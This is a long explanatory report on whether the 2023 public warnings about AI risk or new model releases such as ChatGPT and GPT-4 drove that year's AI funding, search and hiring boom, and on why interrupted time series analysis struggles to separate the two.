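# Did warnings or new models drive the 2023 AI boom? What funding, search and hiring data can show

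## What happened in 2023 and why the causes are entangled

In the spring of 2023, researchers and company leaders issued two public warnings about artificial intelligence. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both warnings appeared during a boom. OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Over the following year, investors put far more money into generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and public interest in the technology rose sharply.

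Some people think the warnings advertised AI and so drew money and talent into building it. Others think the products did this without help, and a third group doubts that records from 2023 can tell the two apart. In this report, the *advocacy effect* is the change in funding, attention or hiring that would not have happened without a public warning about AI risk. The *release effect* is the change in the same three things that would not have happened without the launch of a new AI model or product. This report calls the March document the *pause letter* and the May sentence the *extinction statement*.

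### The calendar

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview, built on a model that had finished training early that year. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) cites an estimate by the investment bank UBS that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December. Hu's *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) gives the bank's January estimate of 100 million monthly users and about 13 million visitors a day, more than double the daily visitors in December. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years.

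These figures are an outside bank's estimates, and the daily one is based on web-traffic data, so they could be off by a good margin. Even a large error wouldn't change the order of events, though. ChatGPT had a mass audience about two months before the pause letter, and OpenAI (2023) announced Microsoft's multi-billion-dollar investment on 23 January, also well before the letter. Neither 2023 warning can have caused ChatGPT's early growth or that investment. The early growth doesn't show how much of the later rise would have happened without the warnings.

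Below are the main dated events up to the end of 2023, and events outside AI that affected the same funding and hiring data.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Release |
| 18–20 January 2023 | Microsoft and Google announce about 10,000 and 12,000 layoffs | Outside AI |
| 23 January | OpenAI announces Microsoft's new investment | Money |
| 1 February | US Federal Reserve raises its interest rate to 4.50–4.75% | Outside AI |
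| 6–7 February | Google announces its chatbot Bard; Microsoft unveils a chat version of its Bing search engine | Release |
| 10 March | Regulators close Silicon Valley Bank | Outside AI |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4; its rival Anthropic releases Claude; Meta announces 10,000 layoffs | Release; outside AI |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to the public in the US and UK | Release |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter; Federal Reserve raises its rate to 4.75–5.00% | Warning; outside AI |
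| 29 March | Press reports the pause letter; TIME publishes Eliezer Yudkowsky's article; UK government publishes its AI regulation paper | Warning; government |
| 31 March | Italy's data protection authority announces a block on ChatGPT, which returns on 28 April | Government |
| 1 May | The New York Times reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has left Google; First Republic Bank fails | Warning; outside AI |
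| 3 May | Federal Reserve raises its rate to 5.00–5.25% | Outside AI |
| 16 May | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies to a US Senate subcommittee | Warning; government |
| 24 May | Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reports results and forecasts a jump in sales | Money |
| 30 May | Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | Warning |
| 12 July | Elon Musk announces a new AI company, xAI | Money |
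| 18 July | Meta releases its Llama 2 model | Release |
| 26 July | Federal Reserve raises its rate to 5.25–5.50%, the year's peak | Outside AI |
| 25 September | Amazon announces an investment in Anthropic | Money |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | Government |
| 1–2 November | UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | Government |
| 17–22 November | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days | Company crisis |
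| 6 December | Google announces its Gemini models | Release |

The causes are hardest to separate in March 2023. In under three weeks, a bank failed, two laboratories released major models, Google opened a chatbot to the public, the Federal Reserve raised rates and the pause letter came out. A monthly funding total can't distinguish the effects of these events.

The events outside AI matter because they hit the same companies. Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of many start-ups and the funds that back them, so its failure disrupted fundraising in general. Higher interest rates hurt young companies of every sort more slowly, by giving investors a decent return on safe assets and making profits expected ten years out worth less today. AI funding therefore rose in 2023 while venture funding in general was falling, and the total raised by AI firms may understate the strength of whatever pushed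 it up. AI's *share* of all venture funding can overstate it, since the share rises when other funding shrinks, even if AI firms raise no more than before. The layoffs complicate the hiring data in a similar way.

The labels in the right-hand column are also less clear-cut than they look. OpenAI published a "system card" alongside GPT-4, describing the model's dangers and the company's efforts to reduce them, so the release included a warning of sorts. Altman's testimony was a warning, but he headed the firm with the most popular product, and television viewers could take it as news about either the risks or the product.

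### What the two warnings contained

Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the six months to write shared safety rules. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

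Future of Life Institute staff wrote the open letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 1,000 people had signed when the press reported on it. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) names Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the signatories, along with at least four Google employees. Nobody at OpenAI had signed.

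Later counts of the letter's signatures disagree. The institute's page shows 31,810, while *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports more than 50,000 within two months. False names may explain part of the gap, since the institute admitted that people had maliciously added others to the list. Either way, the signature count is a poor measure of how much attention the letter received.

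Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through interviews. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, disagreed with nearly every line of the letter. The respondents mostly wanted attention from developers, regulators or the public. The sample is small and includes only people willing to talk, so it cannot represent all the signatories, but it is relevant to the argument about hype because many of these respondents intended the letter to generate publicity.

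The extinction statement's central claim is that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It names no model and requests no particular act. In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that they hoped to "open up discussion" (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). More than 350 people signed at first (Roose, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023).

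Who signed the statement matters more here than how many people did. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio first, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It also lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. The heads of three competing laboratories had signed a claim that their own field might end humanity, and within the day Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether it was a marketing ploy. That suspicion is harder to apply to the pause letter, which no OpenAI employee had signed at its launch and which asked for a stop to the work that OpenAI sold.

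### One letter, two dates

The institute's own page gives 22 March as the pause letter's publication date, and Struckman and Kupiec repeat it, but press reports point to 29 March. Perrigo's article went online at 04:01 UTC that day, one minute past midnight in New York, a common time for embargoes to end. Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) is also from 29 March, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives that date for the signing by Bengio, Mila's founder.

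The document most likely dates from 22 March and its public release from 29 March, though some people saw it before the official release. The institute conceded that somebody had shared the embargoed letter on social media, and Perrigo described the list of names as it stood on Tuesday 28 March, when Altman's name had briefly appeared and then disappeared. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the institute had approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures "weeks before the letter was published", which would put the first approaches close to the release of GPT-4 and perhaps before it.

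The discrepancy doesn't matter in monthly figures, but it can distort results in daily or weekly ones. A researcher who counts from 22 March attributes to the letter changes from a week when hardly anyone had heard of it and the public was trying out GPT-4 and the newly opened Bard. Counting from 29 March is better, but other AI news came out that day too. The British government published its plans for regulating AI, according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) appeared at 6:01 that evening, New York time. Yudkowsky, who led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had worked on AI risk since 2001, had refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. Any change in the data on 30 March could have been a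 response to any of these events.

### How the causes connect

Statisticians call this problem *confounding*, which means mixing up two causes because they occur together or because one brings about the other. For example, big fires bring many fire engines and also do a lot of damage, so a careless observer could conclude that fire engines damage houses. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to ask how much would have burned without the engines. The answer is the *counterfactual*, what the record would have shown if the event in question had not happened. Nobody can observe it, so every figure for the effect of the pause letter depends on an estimate of what 2023 would have looked like without the letter.

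The connections can be drawn as a diagram with four points: releases, warnings, general interest in AI, and investment, meaning both the money and the people that go into building AI. One arrow runs directly from releases to investment, because a product that millions of people use gives investors a reason to fund similar products and gives rivals a reason to hurry.

The documents leave little doubt that model releases also prompted warnings. The pause letter uses GPT-4 as its threshold and cites OpenAI's technical report on the model in its footnotes. Two days after the letter reached the press, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, told subscribers that GPT-4's system card "highlights the need to pause giant AI experiments". This does not make the release the sole cause, because the institute was founded in 2014 and had been warning about AI for years. Without GPT-4, it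 would probably still have published something in 2023, but at a different time, in different words and to a smaller audience.

The effect of warnings on investment is disputed, and it is unclear whether they raise or lower it. The linguist Emily Bender accused the letter's drafters of hype, "helping those building this stuff sell it" (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*). If Bender was right, warnings raise investment. But Peter Reiner, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought the letter gave companies cover for being cautious, and believed that they had slowed down. Warnings may also deter investors by bringing on regulation or the fear of it. They could encourage some investors and deter others at the same time.

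Model releases and warnings both raise general interest in AI, which in turn draws in investors and makes newspapers more willing to print further warnings. An analyst therefore can't isolate the letter's effect by holding interest constant, such as by comparing weeks in which people searched for AI equally often. If the letter drew in money by getting people to talk about AI, that adjustment removes the effect under study. Without the adjustment, the estimate also includes the influence of GPT-4.

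A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a release raises monthly investment by 20 units directly and also provokes a warning, which adds 5 more. Investment rises by 25. The advocacy effect is 5, and the release effect is 25, because without the release there would have been no warning. These effects overlap, so they cannot be split into shares that add up to the whole, and the percentage of the boom that came from the warnings is undefined until someone decides how to assign the overlap. Now suppose the warning lowers investment by 5 instead. Investment still rises by 15 in total, and an observer who credits the warning with that rise gets both the sign and the size of its effect wrong.

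The diagram also contains a loop, because investment pays for later releases. In January, OpenAI said Microsoft's investment would fund its continued research. This loop hardly matters over a few weeks, but over a year, funding helps produce later models and the warnings that follow them.

### Attention to risk, attention to AI, and money for building it

Much of the disagreement about 2023 comes from treating three possible effects of the warnings as one, although evidence for one is not evidence for another. The warnings may have drawn more attention to the *risks* of AI. They may have drawn more attention to AI *in general*, including from people who had no interest in its dangers but wondered what it could do for their business. And they may have brought more *money and people* into building advanced systems.

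Struckman and Kupiec thought the letter had helped make the risks of AI "almost as mainstream as AI itself". That claim is about attention to risk, and it could be true even if total interest in AI stayed the same, with journalists writing about danger instead of homework. The charge of "fuelling hype", which the institute addressed in its Q&A, concerns general interest. Bender's charge extends to sales. For it to be true, someone with money or a career to commit must have read a warning, or caught the excitement around it, and then backed or joined a developer they would otherwise have passed over.

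Searches for "AI risk" are relevant to the first claim, searches for "AI" to the second, and funding rounds and job moves to the third. Funding also has to be sorted by purpose. The pause letter's signatories asked for public funding of safety research, so a grant to a safety group in the summer of 2023 might well be an intended effect of their advocacy. It would not show whether the letter had helped anyone build a larger model. Anthropic is hard to classify because it presents itself as a safety laboratory and also sells Claude, so a researcher who joined it in June 2023 could count as a safety hire or a commercial one.

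## The two explanations: warnings fed the boom, or products did

The idea that people who warn about AI speed up its development is older than both of the 2023 warnings. Altman posted the best-known version on Twitter on 3 February 2023, nearly eight weeks before the press reported the pause letter. He wrote that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that could do any intellectual work a person can. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post, in which Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window", meaning that few people could take the subject seriously in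 public without looking foolish.

The remark was partly a taunt. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), notes that Altman was trolling Yudkowsky for complaining about a race he had helped to start, and that Altman joked about a Nobel Peace Prize. Altman was not a neutral judge of Yudkowsky, who thought Altman's company might kill everyone. Still, Altman's claims in the post are about particular events, which other people have described in more detail.

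### The history behind Altman's remark

In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on AGI, with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in 2010, shortly before they and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind. As Torres tells it, Hassabis followed Thiel home after the conference, asked for money and got $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind the next year. Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded Tallinn that AGI might threaten human survival, and in 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He led Anthropic's initial $124 million funding round in 2021, and in 2023 he was among the first to sign the pause letter.

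*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) gives a similar account of OpenAI. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an early open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder with ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), directed $30 million to OpenAI, then still a non-profit. From 2015 to 2022, leaders of the movement openly backed a recruiting pipeline that brought the AI laboratories some of their best researchers.

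Landau-Taylor also recalls asking two leaders of the campaign to publicise AI risk in 2013 why they expected it to help, since it might inspire people to speed up the research. Both said that was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk. If his memory is right, these two leaders knew about this danger ten years before the pause letter.

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen drew attention to similar doubts among people who worried about AI themselves. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* quoted staff at Lightcone, which had run a Berkeley office for people working on such risks. They thought their community had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* dates their messages to 26 January, so they too were describing events before the pause letter.

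### How a warning could bring in money and people

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (25 January 2023), Holden Karnofsky, who had joined OpenAI's board as part of the 2017 grant, described one way warnings could feed a boom. He asked readers to imagine persuading a friend to care about AI risk. The friend has to accept that AI could soon be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The claim about power has to come first, because nobody worries about a weak technology, and it is also easier to understand. So the friend takes in the power but misses the danger, and sets out to make sure the right people build AI before the wrong ones do.

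Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases but felt unable to name them. He worried most about national security officials, who tend to ask whether their country is ahead. But in the same post on his blog, Cold Takes, he rejected the broader claim that efforts to raise awareness had done net harm by increasing investment in AI. He thought a well-explained warning could avoid the problem, especially if it made clear that AI might harm the people who build it.

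In Karnofsky's account, investors take the warning as evidence that AI is powerful. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will transform the economy. Hundreds of experts then sign a statement that it could end humanity, and the investor reckons they would be three times as likely to sign if the technology were that powerful than if it weren't. The odds go from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9, and the investor's estimate rises from 10% to 25%, which could be enough to justify investing. But if the investor thinks the experts would have signed anything that promoted their companies, whether or not the technology was powerful, the estimate stays at 10%.

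Warnings could also make AGI respectable to discuss. An investor who backed an AGI company in 2010 had to explain a strange bet to colleagues. That is easier to do when famous scientists take the subject seriously, even if they disapprove of the investment. Publicity could matter too, because someone who reads about a frightening chatbot may try it.

Worry itself may also make people want to build. Torres writes that many people who fear AGI also believe somebody will build it eventually, and conclude that it had better be them. These people can fully understand the warning and still join a laboratory.

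*The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes warnings about AI and progress in AI as feeding each other. (Toxoplasma is a parasite that cycles between cats and their prey.) Talk of doom leads some engineers and funders to see AI as an opportunity or a race, and progress makes talk of doom more newsworthy. The essay notes that Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for many years but got a TIME article and a TED talk only after AI had improved a great deal. It also says that public conflict helps both sides spread their ideas.

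The essay offers a hypothesis more than a finding. It describes what engineers and funders might decide after hearing a warning, but names nobody who made such a decision in 2023. Its author was confident of the individual facts but less sure that they added up to a true or useful picture. One commenter asked what the evidence was, and could think of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's new company but nothing else on that scale.

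### The charge that the warnings were advertising

Other critics thought the industry was using fear to sell its products. In the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), published two days after the pause letter reached the press, Brian Merchant argued that OpenAI was selling power, so it helped sales when its chief executive kept telling the public how much the product worried him. In his view, such talk made ordinary users curious and, more importantly, made companies afraid that their competitors would adopt AI first. Merchant cited the historian David Noble, whose studies of factory automation in the 1970s and 1980s found that managers bought machines largely for fear of missing out, whether or not the machines proved very useful.

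The extinction statement drew similar complaints. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Bender called it a "media stunt" that made the companies' technology look far more powerful than it was. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, saw it as a way to distract from problems such as the use of people's data without consent. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in the Los Angeles Times report on the statement, speculated about a link to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then got a say when governments wrote the rules.

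These complaints imply different effects on investment. If Bender was right about exaggerated power, the statement should have made AI companies more attractive to investors. If Luccioni was right, the main result may have been less scrutiny of existing products, which would help the companies' profits without necessarily convincing anyone new to invest. Kantrowitz's suggestion would favour established firms over start-ups.

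Merchant's evidence also comes mostly from OpenAI. He quoted Altman saying he was "a little bit scared" and Sutskever saying the models might one day make it easy to cause great harm. He also criticised an OpenAI paper on how many jobs its technology could affect. That paper is better suited to frightening a corporate buyer than either of the 2023 warnings, because it bears on labour costs. The pause letter fits the theory badly, because its signatories asked the companies to stop.

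Some of the fear also predates the products. Torres, a critic of Altman, quotes him in 2015, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If talk of extinction sold AI, other sellers should have used it too. Microsoft had as much to gain as anyone from demand for OpenAI's models, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up.

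None of this settles whether the warnings worked as advertising, because a sincere warning may still attract investors and a cynical one may convince nobody. The critics may even have weakened the effect they complained about. An investor who believed Merchant or Bender had good reason to ignore a laboratory chief's signature on a warning, as in the example where the estimate stays at 10%.

### Do the stories about DeepMind and OpenAI carry over to 2023?

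Nearly all the first-hand testimony that warnings speed up AI is about how the laboratories began. Thiel and Tallinn backed DeepMind in 2010 and 2011, OpenAI started in 2015, and Anthropic started in 2021. Altman's post and the Lightcone messages date from early 2023, but they describe those earlier events. None of this testimony can show the effects of a letter that the public hadn't yet seen.

If Yudkowsky and his readers had written nothing, DeepMind might have started later, or never, and nobody can say what AI would have looked like in 2023. Torres finds it plausible that there would have been no AGI race at all. But to estimate the advocacy effect of the 2023 warnings, we only need to imagine that year without the pause letter and the extinction statement. All three laboratories would still have existed in March 2023, ChatGPT would still have had its users, and Microsoft would already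 have invested. The account of the early history could therefore be entirely true even if the 2023 warnings had no effect.

Even the early history is uncertain. A commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that Legg had popularised the term AGI and written technical papers on it, so he came from the same circles as Yudkowsky and may not have needed persuading. On that account, Yudkowsky's main contribution to DeepMind was an introduction to a wealthy backer, which may have been important, though Hassabis might have found another. A different commenter compared the argument to blaming Einstein's 1905 papers for Hiroshima without asking what other physicists would have done.

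The same thing may not have been possible on a larger scale in 2023, because the circumstances had changed a lot. Thiel's $1.85 million was enough to start a company, and a conversation at a conference could bring in that much. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was reportedly $10 billion, over 5,000 times as much. A public letter is also very different from a personal introduction. And AGI was a fringe subject in 2010, so a single respected supporter made a big difference.

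On the other hand, investors had far more money in 2023, so a warning could bring in a large sum by persuading only a few of them. If a warning in 2010 won over 10 out of 100 investors with $2 million each, it would bring in $20 million, or 10% of the money available. If a warning in 2023 won over only 1 out of 100 investors with $500 million each, it would bring in $500 million, but only 1% of the money available. People who say that warnings "mattered less" by 2023 and people who say they "moved more money" could both be right.

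Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced xAI in July, which Torres treats as one more case of a person warning about AI while building it. But Musk had been calling AI a danger to humanity for years and had already helped to found one laboratory, so he can't have learned from the letter that AI was important. His case shows that someone can sign a warning and still build AI, but not that the warning led anyone to build it.

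Safety researchers may have had more influence through their work than through their warnings. *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, traces ChatGPT to earlier OpenAI projects that several people had joined out of concern about safety. One was a model that could browse the web, and another used people's ratings of answers to train a model to give better ones. If that history is right, people worried about AI helped make the product that started the boom. But they did it by writing code, so their contribution is part of the release effect. Although the essay is harsh about the safety community, it calls ChatGPT's launch "one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI".

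### Why the products might have been enough

People who credit the products offer a simpler explanation. In WNYC Studios' *Unpacking the Hype About the Thrills and Dangers of AI*, the presenter Brooke Gladstone says that ChatGPT's public launch set off the wave of both anxiety and enthusiasm. OpenAI got attention and money from it, and the excitement then added to the fears behind the March letter. At the start of 2023, an investor could see a product with tens of millions of users and a company that expected $200 million in revenue that year. By March the forecast for 2024 was $1 billion. Investors often back companies on weaker evidence, so these figures are enough to explain why they backed OpenAI, without any theory about the end of the world.

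Competitors reacted before either warning. Google announced Bard and Microsoft unveiled its new Bing less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and seven weeks before the pause letter reached the press. Executives at both companies had just watched a smaller firm win a mass audience. They already employed people who could tell them how powerful the technology was, so they had little to learn from a letter.

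The dates are good evidence of how the race began, but weaker evidence of why it kept growing. Google could announce a chatbot quickly because it already had the models. Hiring thousands of engineers or building data centres takes longer, and companies faced those decisions while the warnings were in the news. By the time Cowen wrote in April, Anthropic had announced plans to raise $5 billion and was publicizing its aim to outdo OpenAI. The announcement looks like ordinary competition, but its date doesn't rule out that the pause letter helped.

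Releases don't automatically bring money to rivals either. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board, in an email that Willison reproduces, that releasing a small model for people to run on their own computers would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A strong product can show investors that a market exists, but it can also persuade them that it's too late to enter, so the release effect is the net of these two influences.

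Those who credit the products also argue that the warnings were a reaction to them. As Cowen put it, "No progress, no real interest in safety issues." Although the LessWrong essay takes the other side, it too credits better AI with getting Yudkowsky onto the TED stage. This makes it unlikely that the warnings started the boom, but they could still have added to it. The pause letter, for example, may have drawn in investors who had ignored GPT-4.

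A better argument for a small advocacy effect is that by 2023 people had less need for experts to vouch for AI's potential. Several commenters on the LessWrong essay made this argument. One accepted that Yudkowsky may have helped to bring OpenAI about, but expected people to pursue advanced AI from then on for profit, power and status, with or without talk of doom. The arithmetic of the earlier example supports this. If an investor who has tried ChatGPT already thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will transform the economy, the same expert statement raises that estimate to about 96%. That is a gain of 6 points, compared with 15 for the investor who started at 10%. The statement probably doesn't change the second investor's decision, because 90% was already enough to invest.

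The effect of the warnings depends on who heard them. Venture capitalists in San Francisco had heard about AGI many times, but a pension fund manager or a minister may have met the idea for the first time on 30 May. ChatGPT also showed only what AI could do in 2023. Somebody deciding whether to fund a laboratory for the next ten years had to judge later models that no one could try, so the opinion of Hinton or Hassabis might matter a lot to them. It matters least to a firm that wants help with its marketing emails, since the firm can test the product for $20 a month.

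### Could the warnings have held investment back?

The warnings may also have lowered investment. The pause letter asked governments to step in if the laboratories didn't stop, and the extinction statement compared AI to nuclear war, which suggests an industry that governments would want to control closely. Investors dislike that prospect because stricter rules can delay a product or shut it out of a market. AI companies took the possibility seriously too. In the week before the extinction statement, Altman said OpenAI might "cease operations" in the European Union because of the bloc's planned AI law, Vice reported.

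A single warning can give an investor reasons both to invest and to hold back. Suppose a start-up has a 10% chance of being worth $1 billion and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is $100 million. After hearing a warning, the investor believes that success would be worth $1.2 billion, because the technology is more powerful than it looked, but also that new rules will reduce the chance of success to 8%. The expected value falls to $96 million, so the start-up is slightly less attractive to invest in even though AI looks more impressive.

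The boom doesn't refute the idea that warnings deterred investors, since funding can rise even if warnings slow it. A more serious problem is that the United States, home to the main laboratories, imposed few requirements on them that summer. Company executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments, which Scientific American called "toothless". An investor who feared a moratorium in April had less reason to fear one by August. So if the warnings did deter investors, the effect should have been largest in the first few months and then faded, at least in America.

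Regulation can also shift investment between AI companies. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests, and a start-up with ten employees may not. If investors expected the biggest firms to help write the rules, as Kantrowitz suspected, they would have had a reason to favour OpenAI over a small competitor. Total investment could fall while the leading laboratories raised more than ever, even though the pause letter was mainly concerned with those laboratories.

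Cowen and Landau-Taylor expect warnings to speed up AI by drawing in the government. Cowen called people who warn of doom "the greatest accelerationists" because talk of extinction puts AI in the hands of the national security establishment, which he didn't expect to behave as they hoped. Landau-Taylor predicts that a US government convinced of AI's power would fund the research for military purposes, as it has with other powerful technologies. Both are forecasts about public spending over many years, so venture funding in 2023 can't confirm or refute them.

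### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations imply that AI funding would be higher at the end of 2023 than at the start, so the yearly total can't distinguish between them. They differ on when growth should speed up, which companies should benefit and what people should search for online. The predictions below assume each effect acts alone, though in practice several could act at once. Funding rounds can also take months to arrange, so money announced in April may reflect a decision made in February.

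| Record | If warnings fed the boom | If products did it | If warnings held investment back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Growth speeds up after 29 March and again after 30 May, beyond what earlier releases would have produced | Growth speeds up after ChatGPT's launch and again after GPT-4, with no extra rise after the warnings | Growth slows after the warnings, then recovers if strict rules fail to appear |
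| AI and non-AI funding | AI pulls further ahead of other sectors after the warnings, mainly through laboratories aiming at AGI | AI pulls ahead from early 2023, including firms that sell everyday tools and have no link to AGI | AI's lead grows more slowly after the warnings, and money moves from small developers to large ones |
| Searches | Searches for AI risk jump, and searches for AI in general and for AI products follow | Product names jump first, and searches for AI risk follow | Searches for AI risk and regulation jump, with no lasting rise in searches for products |
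| Hiring | More people apply to or join the leading laboratories after the warnings, and some give the warnings as a reason | Ordinary companies start advertising for generative AI skills soon after ChatGPT, and laboratories hire to match their rivals | Laboratories hire fewer engineers than planned and more lawyers and policy staff |

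## The case that 2023 data cannot separate them: interrupted time series

People who hold the third view think that no analysis of the 2023 records can separate the effect of advocacy from the effect of model releases. The problem appears in the study most researchers would try first, an *interrupted time series*. The researcher measures something at regular intervals before and after a dated event, fits a trend to the earlier measurements, and projects that trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the event. The researcher then treats any departure from the projection as the event's effect.

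Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, teach the method using Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. From 59 months of hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies, they estimated that the ban reduced admissions by 11%. The ban suits the method because it started on one day and the heart responds quickly to cleaner air. Among other possible causes, they considered a new blood test for heart damage, but hospitals had been adopting it gradually since 2000, so it is unlikely to explain a sudden drop in January 2005.

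### The equation

The usual statistical model is a *segmented regression*, which fits one straight line before the event and another after it:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Y is the outcome at time T, and T₀ is the time of the event. X is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the slope before the event, β₂ is the jump in level at the event, and β₃ is the change in slope after it. If the pause letter added 2 points at once and then another 0.1 points a day, β₂ would be 2 and β₃ would be 0.1. Thirty days later, the letter's total effect would be 5 points.

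Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected their tutorial to use this version of the equation. The original version multiplied β₃ by T instead of T − T₀. It gives the same two lines, but its β₂ is not the jump at the event. In the example above, with the letter on day 81 of the data, β₂ would be −6.1, and a reader could easily conclude that the letter had lowered a series it had raised.

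The researcher also has to decide whether to look for a jump, a change in slope, a temporary bump or a delayed effect. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise making this choice before looking at the outcome, because someone who tries enough shapes will find one that fits random variation. That advice is hard to follow here because nobody has a well-tested theory of how an open letter affects venture capital, so an analyst of 2023 could defend almost any of these shapes.

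### Serial correlation, lags and anticipation

Public interest in AI on a Tuesday is usually close to what it was on Monday. Statisticians call this *serial correlation*, and ordinary regression ignores it by treating each day's measurement as independent. If the correlation between one day's random noise and the next day's is 0.6, 100 days of data estimate an average only about as precisely as 25 independent days would. The ordinary standard error, which measures how uncertain an estimate is, is then about half as large as it should be.

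Correcting for serial correlation can change whether an effect is statistically significant. In *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023) analysed childhood pneumonia admissions in Kenya before and after a vaccine was introduced. Ordinary regression gave a 27% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 39.8%. One standard correction hardly changed the estimate but widened the interval to between −2.2% and 47.0%, which includes zero. In *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021) tested several methods on simulated data and found that all of them underestimated the serial correlation, which generally made the intervals too narrow.

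Brogly and McElroy (2025) had a related problem when they studied AI's influence on the news. In *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, they fitted segmented regressions to 175 features of the writing in 451 million headlines and links. With hundreds of models to fit, they chose not to correct for serial correlation. They found that 91 of the features changed significantly and lastingly after the launch of ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, but also after earlier models that were unlikely to have influenced the news, such as DeepMind's Gopher, which the public could never use. They discarded all 91. Had they not tested the earlier dates as a form of placebo test, they could have mistaken the changes for effects of ChatGPT.

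Lags also make the causes hard to separate. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend outcomes that respond either quickly or after a known delay. A study of a smoking ban can therefore use heart attacks but not lung cancer, which follows smoking after a long and variable time. In 2023, internet searches tended to respond quickly to news, while funding rounds followed after a longer, less predictable delay. An investor who read the pause letter in March might not have signed a deal until July, after the extinction statement and during a new round of AI announcements. Looking for the letter's effect three months later wouldn't separate it from GPT-4's effect on investors, which might arrive after about the same delay.

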